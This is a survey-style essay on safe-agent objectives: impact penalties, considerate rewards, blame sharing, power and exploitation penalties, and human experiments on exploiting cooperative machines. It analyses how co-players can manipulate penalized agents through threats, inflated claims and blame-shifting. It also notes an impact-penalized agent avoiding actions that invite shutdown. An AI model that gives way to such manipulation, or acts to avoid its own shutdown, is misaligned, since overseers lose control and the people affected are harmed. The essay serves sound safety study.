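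Arbital's *Low impact* describes an earlier proposal with a similar flaw. The penalty was a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero, so the agent would have spent all its effort reducing tiny chances of very large penalties.

### Making harm free

A co-player can also use an inaction baseline to get the agent to do damage. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that its own work changes almost nothing, because the other would have done the same, but together they may change a great deal. Similarly, if a co-player is certain to knock down a wall unless the agent does it first, the agent can knock it down with almost no penalty, and the co-player gets the wall removed without doing the work.

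Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether other AIs exist and what they produce. They call this a patch for one particular problem and don't claim that it prevents others.

### Ways to make threats fail

A threat works only if the agent thinks it is likely enough to be carried out. If the agent assigns probability p to the threat to cut the value to 6, its expected penalty for working is 2p, so the threat succeeds only when p is above 0.5. A threat to destroy all of the auxiliary value succeeds at any probability above 0.2. Like an agent with worst-case weighting, an impact-penalized agent can therefore give in to a severe threat that it thinks is probably a bluff.

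The agent must also look far enough ahead to predict the reaction. If it compared the two worlds immediately after its action, it would miss the blocked road, but it would also miss any delayed damage it caused itself. A trained AI may not follow the formula at all. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) warns that writing down the motives we want doesn't tell us how to train them into an AI. So neither designers nor other agents can assume that a trained agent will respond to threats as the calculations predict.

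To limit how much the agent can lose, a designer could ignore any fall in value below the lowest level an accident could plausibly cause. With a floor of 9, the agent loses only 0.5 from the threat to block the road, so it does the task. However, the agent would then have no reason to avoid causing damage that pushed the value below 9.

Overman and Bayati adjust the penalty weight λ during use. If the adjustment also responded to violations that a co-player had provoked, the co-player could raise λ and then succeed with smaller threats.

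A narrower penalty gives co-players fewer ways to threaten the agent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which were traps that would harm an absent team. A penalty on harming that team reduced the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Blocking a road that the agent might need would not trigger such a penalty. But the designer has to know in advance which harms to penalize, and impact penalties exist because designers usually don't know this.

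Surrogate goals, the subject of *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), reduce the harm from threats. The designer makes the agent care about something harmless, such as a co-player burning its own money, as much as it cares about real damage. A co-player can then threaten the harmless thing instead. The agent gives in just as often, but if it refuses and the co-player carries out the threat, nobody else gets hurt.

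The most direct response is for the agent to ignore any reaction meant to influence it. In the example, it would calculate as if the road would stay open, and do the task. A co-player who knew this would gain nothing from the threat, though one who blocked the road out of spite could still do damage. Arbital similarly suggests keeping an AI from modelling distant hackers at all, since they might manipulate what it perceives.

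An agent designed to ignore part of the world can have problems when it encounters that part. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs that aim a laser at an asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate, assuming that the other AI is off. This works while they are separate. If they were robots that could see each other, each would need a complicated explanation for what it saw, and nobody could predict how they would behave. An agent designed to ignore threats might have the same problem when it reached a blocked road.

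It is also hard to decide which reactions the agent should ignore. A neighbour who promises to complain if a robot blocks the driveway is trying to influence it, and so is a designer who promises to switch it off if it misbehaves. Turner wanted his agent to respond to that kind of warning. Shutdown reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent avoids anything that would make people more likely to shut it down. A competitor's threat affects the same calculation, so the designer would have to specify whose reactions the agent should heed. That requires the same judgement about acceptable influence that Turner couldn't avoid with scapegoating.

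## Simulation: penalties designed for several agents

The impact penalties in the last section measure what the agent itself can still reach or achieve, so other people matter only as causes of change. Several research groups have instead added terms for other agents to the objective. Some of these terms protect people from the penalized agent, and others protect the penalized agent from its co-players.

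### Counting other people's losses

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an agent extra reward for leaving the world in a state where others can do well. When the agent finishes its job in state s′, its reward for that step is

α₁ × task reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a guess at how much reward someone else can expect from s′ onwards, P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, and γ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficient" α₂ serves the same purpose as λ. If other people can expect losses, the extra term lowers the agent's score, as a safety penalty would.

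The team tested the idea in Craft-World, a grid inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents each had to make a box, which took wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. Every step cost a point. In one experiment both worked at once, with the agent learning by trial and error and the co-player following a fixed script:

| α₂ | What the agent does | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
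| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the co-player use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Each threshold is the agent's loss divided by the co-player's gain. The agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the co-player 90, so a caring coefficient of 1/90 is enough. If the agent lets the co-player go first, it loses 8 points and the co-player gains 8, so this requires a coefficient of 1, and their combined score doesn't change.

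In another experiment, the co-player arrived after the agent had left. At high values of α₂, the agent lost 12 points by carrying extra wood to the factory for the co-player, although the co-player could have fetched the wood itself and lost no more points than the agent did.

A considerate agent may also restrict one person to please another. In another example, a gardener loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through their garden. At α₂ = 1, the agent takes the longer path around the garden. At α₂ = 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. This resembles clinginess, except that the agent stops other people's actions on the gardener's behalf.

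### Overstating a need

The co-players in these tests couldn't misreport their rewards, because the agent already knew them. Suppose instead that the agent has to ask. The co-player would gain 8 points from using the key first, and the agent would lose 8 by waiting. At α₂ = 0.6, the agent counts the co-player's gain as only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points, so it goes first. If the co-player claims to lose 2 points per step instead of 1, its apparent gain doubles to 16. The agent then counts that gain as 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 points, which is more than 8, so it waits. The co-player gains 8 points by exaggerating, and the agent loses 8.

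A large enough claim could stop the agent from finishing at all. The agent receives the extra term only when it finishes, so if the term is very negative, the agent can score higher by stalling. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a loss of 1 point per step, an agent that stalls forever loses 100 points in total. At α₂ = 1, the agent never finishes if it believes that others will lose more than 100 points whatever it does. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the agent always finishes if there is no discounting, it loses points at every step and finishing is possible.

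Their other versions change who can exploit the agent. One uses only the worst V that has any probability, so a co-player only has to make an extreme need seem possible. Another counts losses from the starting state but not gains. In an example where several agents take turns playing with a doll, the doll stays where it is under this version because moving it would be worse for one of them. So a single person who claims to be worse off can block a change that helps everyone else.

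A version based on tasks is harder to exploit. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), by the same team, describes an agent that earns α₂ times the probability that the next person can start the task they want to do. For example, a robot chef in a student kitchen cleans up and leaves some milk. The paper calls α₂ a "budget" for how much the agent will lose to keep the task possible. Since a probability can't exceed 1, nobody can raise the budget by claiming to want the milk desperately. They can only claim to be more likely to want it. This protection disappears in a further version that weights each task by its value to the person.

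A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this definition to the people whose judgements train an AI, and defines a weaker form that allows a small gain from lying. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) points out that people who share one robot have a reason to misrepresent their preferences, because the robot can't suit everyone perfectly. A sequel, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (2020), finds rules that make honesty worthwhile in fairly simple problems, but describes the general problem as open.

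The agent could invent the value functions itself instead of asking for them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* penalizes the average loss across situations that its agent imagines. Nobody can exaggerate their needs to such an agent, but the needs it imagines may not match anyone's real needs.

### Protecting a bystander's options

Measuring what people are able to do is another way to avoid relying on what they say they want. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a measure called empowerment, the amount of information a person's actions carry about the outcome. Someone whose actions make no difference to the outcome has zero empowerment.

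Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to help one user on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, while a bystander pursued its own goals. Across 400 layouts and two training objectives, the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with a randomly moving assistant in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on the objective and on what the assistant could do. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it did whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. An assistant that had the same ability but maximized the user's empowerment had the lowest rate, 27%. The researchers suggest that it had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already allowed for a bystander moving at random.

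Their preliminary remedy was to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The bystander followed a fixed plan throughout, so it couldn't exploit this objective.

A real bystander might get more room from the assistant just by varying their route. By the paper's definition, someone who always takes the same route has no empowerment to lose, because their next move carries no new information. Someone who chooses evenly among four routes can have up to 2 bits. An assistant that followed this definition exactly would give erratic people protection that predictable people don't get.

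*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases its objective on the goals a person is able to reach. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a second goal adds 1 bit but a ninth adds only 0.17. This sensibly favours people with few options, but it also gives a co-player a reason to hide its options.

### Dividing a shared penalty

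When several penalized agents work together, each may do something harmless that becomes harmful in combination. One robot carrying a large shelf through a corridor is no trouble, but several of them block the way for people. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a central monitor that knows the penalty for the joint result and divides it among the robots. Leaving out a tiny constant, the division is

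bᵢ = ½ × (largest possible penalty + the part of the penalty that robot i could have avoided)

blame of robot i = joint penalty × bᵢ / (sum of all the b's)

The monitor finds the harm a robot could have avoided by changing only the things that the robot controls and that affect the harm, such as the size of its shelf. The robots then plan again, each with its own share as a penalty. They still put their tasks first, and use the penalty to choose among equally good ways of doing them.

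The shares always add up to the whole penalty. This deals with the problem raised on Arbital, in which two AIs with the same task can each truthfully calculate that its own contribution changes almost nothing. Suppose that N robots with large shelves cause a penalty of ln(N + 1), a simple case of the formula used in the experiments. Ten robots cause a penalty of 2.40, but removing any one of them lowers it by only 0.095. If the monitor penalized each robot only for the difference it made, the penalties would total 0.95. Blame assignment gives each robot a penalty of 0.24, which adds up to the full 2.40.

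In simulations of underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse, the method reduced side effects more than the alternatives did. The researchers also tested two small wheeled robots in a room where the robots couldn't avoid every side effect. The robots were in harmful states 40.33% of the time with no penalty and 10.33% with the best version of blame assignment. A reward adapted from *Be Considerate* did worse than no penalty, at 46.83%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that each robot's penalty was smaller when there were only two of them, so each did less to avoid side effects.

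### Shifting the blame

All these robots cooperated, but a robot from another firm might try to reduce its share of the blame, and the formula makes this possible. Suppose the joint penalty is 10, the largest possible, and a co-player's robot could have avoided 6 of it while the penalized agent could have avoided 2. Their b's are 8 and 6, so the co-player gets 5.7 of the blame and the agent 4.3. If the co-player's owner replaces its robot with one that can carry only large shelves, the new robot could have avoided none of the penalty. The co-player's b falls to 5 and its blame to 4.5, while the agent's blame rises to 5.5, even though both robots behave exactly as before.

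A robot's share of the blame matters because, in the main simulations, only the half of the robots with the most blame changed their plans. A co-player that can't act differently leaves others to adjust, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws away the steering wheel. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses two agents that both risk not braking and then collide, and finds it reasonable to hold the one that could certainly have prevented the collision more responsible. The paper also studies agents that weigh reward against the responsibility they may incur. In Chicken, such an agent would have an extra reason to yield to a less capable co-player, unless the rule also blamed the co-player for making itself less capable.

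Because the robots put their tasks first, a co-player can't make one of them abandon its task by threatening to cause side effects. No amount of blame outweighs the task. This priority also limits how much good the penalty can do, since the robots avoid harm only when doing so doesn't reduce their task reward. Objectives of this kind can include slack, a fixed amount of task reward that the agent may give up to reduce harm. A co-player's threats can then make the agent lose no more than that amount, however large the threatened harm.

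Other researchers have studied how blame can go to the wrong agent. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) considers an observer who isn't sure how the agents behave. One of its rules gives each agent the least blame consistent with what the observer knows, so uncertainty never increases an agent's blame. A co-player could still lower its own blame by being hard to observe, but this wouldn't raise anyone else's. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales each agent's penalty by a responsibility score, so errors in the score carry over to the penalty.

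*AUDITA* (2026) examines whether a group of agents can deliberately frame a victim by raising its responsibility. It treats the group's departures from expected behaviour as possible causes of the victim becoming decisive. The method produces a certificate that measures each framer's part and that others can check by replaying the events. Its authors say they know of no related earlier work that addresses this problem. The certificate would come too late for an agent that had already given way to avoid blame, though the prospect of one might deter the framers.

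### Penalizing a co-player's power

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) proposes penalizing an agent for letting others have power over it, whereas the power penalties in the first section discourage an agent from gaining power. The paper defines a co-player's power as the reward the agent would lose if the co-player took its most harmful action for one step and then returned to its normal behavior. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times this power.

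In their Attack-Defense game, each player can take a profitable but exposed action (X), defend itself (Y) or attack (Z). The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Co-player X | Co-player Y | Co-player Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent Y | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Agent Z | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a penalty, both players choose X and get 3. But an attack would take all 3 points from an agent that chose X, so X is worth 3 − 3λ to the penalized agent. Y is worth 2 whatever the co-player does. The agent therefore defends itself by choosing Y once λ exceeds 1/3.

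The value 3 − 3λ also follows from assuming that the co-player attacks with probability λ. A self-interested co-player would never attack, because attacking earns it nothing, so the penalized agent gives up 1 point for protection it may not need. The co-player gets 3 by choosing X whether or not the agent defends itself, so the agent's caution lowers its own payoff here without letting the co-player exploit it. The caution may even help the agent, since nobody can extract a concession by threatening an attack that would do no damage.

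Li and Dennis also give a larger game with intermediate choices, where the most profitable action earns 3 but loses 2 under attack, and the safest earns 1 whether or not it is attacked. The best choice becomes safer in steps as λ rises past 0.2, 0.4, 0.67 and 1, so a designer can get part of the protection by giving up only part of the earnings.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof needs payoffs that depend in a simple way on the players' actions. A power penalty also depends on what the co-player was going to do, because that determines how much worse the co-player's most harmful move would be by comparison.

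Li and Dennis avoid this problem by building a second game. With probability λ, an adversary takes control of the co-player for one randomly chosen step and tries to hurt the agent. Otherwise everyone plays normally. The average payoff in this game equals the penalized objective in the original one, as it did for action X above. Nash's theorem applies to the second game, so the original game also has an equilibrium. They state the result for any λ, but the proof uses λ as a probability, so it covers only values up to 1.

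The agent has to recalculate the penalty in every state. If it counted only the power that others had at the start, it would stop protecting itself after the first hostile move, because its model allows for only one such move and it would therefore treat a co-player as less of a threat after an attack than before.

### Two ways to train it

Li and Dennis used the adversary in a training method called sample-based power regularization (SBPR). At each step, with probability λ, SBPR replaces the partner's action with a harmful one, and the agent learns from the results. Their other method, power regularization via intrinsic motivation (PRIM), calculates at each step how much damage the partner could do and subtracts λ times that amount from the reward. PRIM gives a steadier signal than SBPR, but it needs a simulator that can go back and try the harmful action.

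They tested both in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One agent could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needed three of the same ingredient. The pair shared a nearby pot, and each also had a private pot further away. If one used the shared pot and the other its private pot, they could make nine soups, but a single wrong ingredient would spoil a soup in the shared pot. If both used their private pots, they could make eight and neither could interfere with the other. At λ = 0.25, averaged over five runs:

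| Training | Task reward | Power over the first agent | Power over the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

The penalized agents gave up about a tenth of their task reward and reduced their partners' power by about half or more.

In a second version, the ingredients were chemicals that exploded if mixed, and an explosion subtracted 100,000 points. With λ set to 0.0001, PRIM earned 94.2 and kept each agent's exposure below 140. SBPR earned 105.0, but the agents' exposures averaged about 297,000 and 78,000. At that λ, SBPR would insert a harmful action in only about one episode in a hundred, which is too seldom for the agents to learn from reliably. A method that learns from sampled attacks can therefore miss rare disasters, for which a penalty is most needed.

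In both kitchens the agents trained together and shared one reward. The adversary was purely hostile and had nothing to gain. Li and Dennis's equilibrium proof also covers players with different interests, but they didn't test that case experimentally.

### Misleading messages

A co-player can also have power over an agent through what it tells the agent. In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) extended the penalty to messages. Their measure compares the reward the agent expects after the real message with the reward it would expect after the most damaging one.

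In one test, three agents searched a five-by-five grid for a target. Each could see only the squares next to it, so they shared what they saw. Agents trained without the penalty found the target every time with honest messages, 84% of the time with no messages, and never with misleading messages from an opponent. Agents trained with a penalty weight of 0.25 found it every time in all three conditions.

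The other test shows how distrust can reduce an agent's reward. An agent had to open its door no earlier than its partner's door opened, and earned more for finishing sooner. If it trusted a message that the partner was friendly, it could open the door immediately and earn 1. The agent trained with the penalty waited to see what the partner did, and earned about 0.46 in training. When the messages were hostile, it earned 0.497, compared with 0.368 for an agent trained without the penalty.

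So the penalty made an agent robust with almost no loss of reward in the search, where it could manage alone, but reduced its reward by about half at the doors, where trusting other agents saved time. Piazza and colleagues note that designers have to tune the weight for each environment. They also warn that adding up what each co-player could do alone may understate what a coalition could do.

### Penalizing exploitation itself

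Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, put exploitation into the objective by name. Their method, SEPO, trains language models to play games using

score = payoff − λₑ × exploitation − λ꜀ × collusion − λₓ × harm to outsiders

Exploitation is the advantage that aggressive opponents get over the agent. Collusion means coordinating with a partner in ways that harm others, as when two bidders both bid low. The measure of harm to outsiders depends on the game. In negotiations, for example, it's the share of talks that break down.

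Consider what an exploitation penalty does in a single bargain. A co-player demands 8 of 10 points, and the agent can take the remaining 2 or refuse, leaving both with nothing. If the penalty is λ times the co-player's lead, accepting scores 2 − 6λ and refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses once λ exceeds 1/3. More generally, it accepts a share x only if

x ≥ 10λ / (1 + 2λ)

At λ = 1 the agent insists on at least 3.3 points, and at λ = 3 on at least 4.3. A co-player that knows this does best by offering that minimum. Unlike a penalty for failed talks, this penalty makes the agent a stronger bargainer, because it in effect commits the agent to refusing lopsided deals.

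The terms can work against each other, though. To protect outsiders, the designer might also deduct 6 points from the agent's score whenever talks break down. At λ = 3, the agent will then settle for 3.4 points instead of 4.3, which benefits the co-player.

### Three pools of opponents

SEPO estimates its terms by having the model play against scripted opponents in three pools. The training pool supplies the ordinary payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, it includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The exploit pool contains aggressive players, such as one that always defects. The collusive pool contains partners that make harmful coordination easy, such as a bidder that always bids low.

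Arumugam and colleagues have a rule that each script goes in only one pool, because an opponent with two roles would reward and penalize the same behaviour. They call such an overlap a bug that cancels the safety signal. But their list of opponents breaks this rule in three of the five games. In the simpler negotiation, for instance, the script that demands 8 of the 10 points is in both the training pool and the exploit pool.

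### Why a constant penalty teaches nothing

The training algorithm runs the same situation several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. Suppose two attempts score 5 and 3. The average is 4, so the first gets +1 and the second −1. If the trainer subtracts a penalty of 2 from both, they score 3 and 1, the average is 2, and the results are still +1 and −1. A penalty can therefore change what the model learns only if it's larger for some attempts than for others.

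The paper's remedy is to measure exploitation separately for each attempt, against a newly drawn opponent. But the printed algorithm calculates one penalty for each training opponent and subtracts it from every attempt. The paper also argues that comparing attempts round by round prevents the penalty from cancelling, but a penalty shared by all the attempts still cancels within each round. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the three penalties had no effect and any improvement came from the ordinary payoff. The experiments can't rule this out, because they include no model trained the same way on payoff alone.

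### Results in five games

The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B. Each model first imitated thousands of games by scripted experts and then trained with SEPO. The figures show how much more the exploit pool earned than the model, so lower is better:

| Game | Model | Before training | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
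| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | Qwen | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Simple negotiation | Gemma | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| | Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Negotiation with private values | Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| | Qwen | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Qwen | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

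(Another table in the paper gives Gemma's figures in the prisoner's dilemma as 0.70, 0.83 and 0.70. In both tables, SEPO leaves the model where it started.)

Compared with the untrained models, SEPO reduced exploitation in five of the ten cases, made no difference in one and increased it in four. Imitation increased exploitation in half the cases, mainly in the negotiations, where the models learned to concede too readily.

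Gemma did best in the negotiation with private values, where it bargained over several items without knowing their worth to the other side. Its payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93, while exploitation rose only slightly. Qwen did badly in the same game, partly because it struggled to state its offers in the required format. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, Qwen's exploitation reached zero partway through training but had risen to 0.85 by the end, so the zero in the table depends on stopping at the right moment.

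In the auction, both models still had negative overall safety scores after training. Arumugam and colleagues say that no Nash equilibrium exists against an opponent that always bids high. Every finite game has one, so a more likely explanation for the negative scores is that a bidder can't stop a rival from overpaying.

A model with a zero in the table may still be exploitable. In negotiations, the opponent also has no advantage when talks collapse and both sides get nothing. The exploit pools are also small, with only one or two fixed scripts per game. For example, the pool for the eight-round prisoner's dilemma has no player that cooperates for seven rounds and defects in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond.

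### The same shared job under different penalties

The collaborate-or-defect game from the section on shared work allows a direct comparison. Both players earn 1 if at least one of them collaborates, and each collaborator loses 0.4. As before, the partner collaborates 90% of the time, so an unpenalized agent defects.

With a power penalty, defecting is worth 0.9 − 0.9λ, because the partner could ruin the result by defecting too. Collaborating is worth 0.6 and gives the partner no power. The agent therefore collaborates once λ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as in the Attack-Defense game. The partner can then stop working and get 1, while the agent does the job and gets 0.6. A penalty that was safe from exploitation in one game thus allows free-riding in another, as strategic risk aversion does when only one side has it.

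An exploitation penalty has the opposite effect. If the partner never works, an agent that does the job gets 0.6 and trails the partner by 0.4, so doing the job is worth 0.6 − 0.4λ to the agent. Once λ exceeds 1.5, the agent stops working and both get nothing. A partner that expects this has a reason to do its share, but the job goes undone if the partner can't work or doesn't understand the agent's objective.

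The considerate agent maximizes a weighted sum of the two payoffs. If the costs are equal, it prefers doing the job itself to leaving it to the partner only when α₂ is above 1. If the partner claims its cost is 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.5.

| What the objective counts | Pressing the agent to yield | Free-riding | Triggering the penalty | Co-players in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's losses | Works if the co-player overstates its losses | Works if it overstates its costs | A large claimed loss can stop the agent from finishing | A fixed script, or a learner that arrived later |
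| A share of joint blame | Fails if tasks come first | An inflexible co-player leaves the adjusting to others | A co-player can shift blame by limiting its own options | Cooperative robots |
| A co-player's power over the agent | Can make the agent give up shared resources | Works if failure would hurt the agent | The ability to do harm is enough | Partners trained together, and hostile adversaries |
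| Exploitation by a co-player | Makes the agent refuse lopsided deals | Can make the agent stop working | A penalty on failed talks weakens its refusals | Fixed scripts |

No co-player in these tests learned about the agent's penalty and adapted to exploit it. The entries on exploitation are therefore inferred from the objectives, and trained agents may behave differently.

The power penalty can make an agent yield even when no one threatens it. Unlike an impact-penalized agent, Li and Dennis's agent gives the worst possible move a fixed weight of λ, however unlikely that move is. Another agent therefore gains nothing by bluffing, but a lot by acquiring the ability to do damage. In the kitchen, a partner with no penalty could get the shared pot to itself just by being able to reach it, without spoiling any soup.

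## Experiments: how people treat cautious and cooperative machines

Unlike the simulated co-players in the last section, people can discover an agent's caution and adapt to it. Behavioural economists have used short games with small cash prizes to study how people treat machines that often cooperate. Participants in these experiments were not told that a machine had a safety penalty, so the experiments test only part of the argument: whether people take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate.

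### Trusting the machine and exploiting it anyway

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once, against another person or an AI, and knew which. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game. In most experiments, the instructions described the AI as software under development that would care about outcomes much as people do.

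The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, so that both get 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. When the first player was a person, 75% of second players shared, compared with only 34% when it was an AI. The second players already knew that the first player had trusted them, so they had no reason to take the 100 points out of fear that the first player wouldn't cooperate.

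In the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, both players chose at the same time. Karpus and colleagues therefore also asked people what they expected the other player to do:

| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
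| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

(About 200 people played each game, except for the Trust game, which 403 people played. None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant.)

These predictions separate distrust from exploitation. Someone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma may only be protecting themselves if they expect the other player to defect, but is exploiting the other player if they expect cooperation. Among people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

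The Stag Hunt tested whether people enjoy beating machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but gets 50 points instead of 100. People cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a person, and the difference was not significant. So they exploited the AI mostly when doing so could earn them more points.

A final experiment used a new game in which one player could do the other a favour at some risk and with nothing to gain. When a person had done the favour, 43% of players returned it, compared with 22% when an AI had. Players who exploited the AI also reported less guilt than those who exploited a person.

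The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for Chicken, the closest of these games to a pedestrian meeting a careful car. Karpus and colleagues found significant differences in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma using one-sided tests, but both differences would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The team later repeated the Trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI, one of which said its earnings would go to an institution. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

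If 34% of second players share, trusting them earns the AI 0.34 × 70 = 24 points on average, which is less than the 30 points for ending the game. An AI that maximized only its points would therefore end the game. But suppose a safety penalty subtracted more than 6 points for ending the game, perhaps because the designer wanted to discourage the AI from abandoning joint work. The AI would then keep trusting people, even though it would earn more points, before the penalty is counted, by ending the game.

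### Japan and the United States

The result depends on where people live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Japan played the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. In the Trust game, 56% of second players shared with the AI and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with both at almost the same rate (41% and 42%). Neither difference was significant. Trusting a Japanese second player would earn the AI about 39 points on average, so the same trusting AI would gain in Japan and lose in the United States.

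Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for American players. Americans who exploited a person rated theirs at 1.5. But the study can't show that guilt prevented anyone from exploiting the AI, because players rated their guilt only after the game.

The study also doesn't show that Japanese people never exploit machines, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it observed. The difference between the countries was clear in the Trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma alone. The American data came from 2019 and the Japanese data from 2021, during the pandemic.

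### Where other experiments disagree

Several later experiments found that people cooperate about as much with machines as with each other, but one of them also shows that similar cooperation rates can hide exploitation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. People cooperated with human partners 50.7% of the time and with AI partners 47.8% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

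Their reasons for defecting did differ. The paper's percentages imply that people exploited an AI partner in about 21% of their choices and a human partner in 15%. In 31% of their choices with an AI and 35% with a human, they defected because they expected their partner to defect. The extra trust in AI partners and the extra exploitation of them almost cancelled out. Exploitation's share of defections was highest when the partner was an AI with a female label, so a designer who gives a cautious assistant a woman's name may make it easier to exploit.

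Other studies have not found the same pattern as Karpus and colleagues. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between how much people cooperated with a machine and with other people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. When the game was repeated a fixed number of times, people cooperated less with the machine. They were also more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate, even though it was playing on behalf of a person.

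People may also trust machines less in some settings. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was making another person's decisions. They behaved normally when they weren't sure whether an AI was involved. This fits the earlier argument that a penalized agent is safer if others can't recognize it.

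The difference in how people treat humans and AIs may disappear in groups. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) found that people in mixed groups cooperated about equally whether a group member was labeled human or AI, and responded mainly to how the group behaved. This may be because contributing less to a mixed group also hurts its human members. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that kept its promises, whether the partner was a human or an AI.

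### Machines that cooperate unconditionally

A safety penalty can make an agent accommodating no matter what the other player does, so it matters whether people treat unconditional cooperation differently from conditional cooperation. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,152 people playing a prisoner's dilemma. They met a new partner every round and exchanged messages with that partner before playing. (The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines, not a term in an objective.) Some partners were other people. The rest were language-model agents of three kinds: selfish agents, cooperative agents that aimed to help their partner, and "fair" agents that balanced their own interest against the common interest but slightly favoured their own.

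The cooperative agents consistently kept their promises, but people cooperated with them significantly less than with other people. The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, yet people cooperated with them about as much as with other people. When the researchers asked what other participants would do, people who had played with cooperative agents were split over whether others would exploit the agents or cooperate in return.

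Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with the fair agents, which occasionally broke their promises. These agents also wrote different messages and reached more agreements, so the broken promises may not have caused the extra cooperation. The result therefore doesn't mean that designers should make careful agents lie occasionally. But the experiment suggests that an agent with some regard for its own interest can get better treatment than one that only tries to help.

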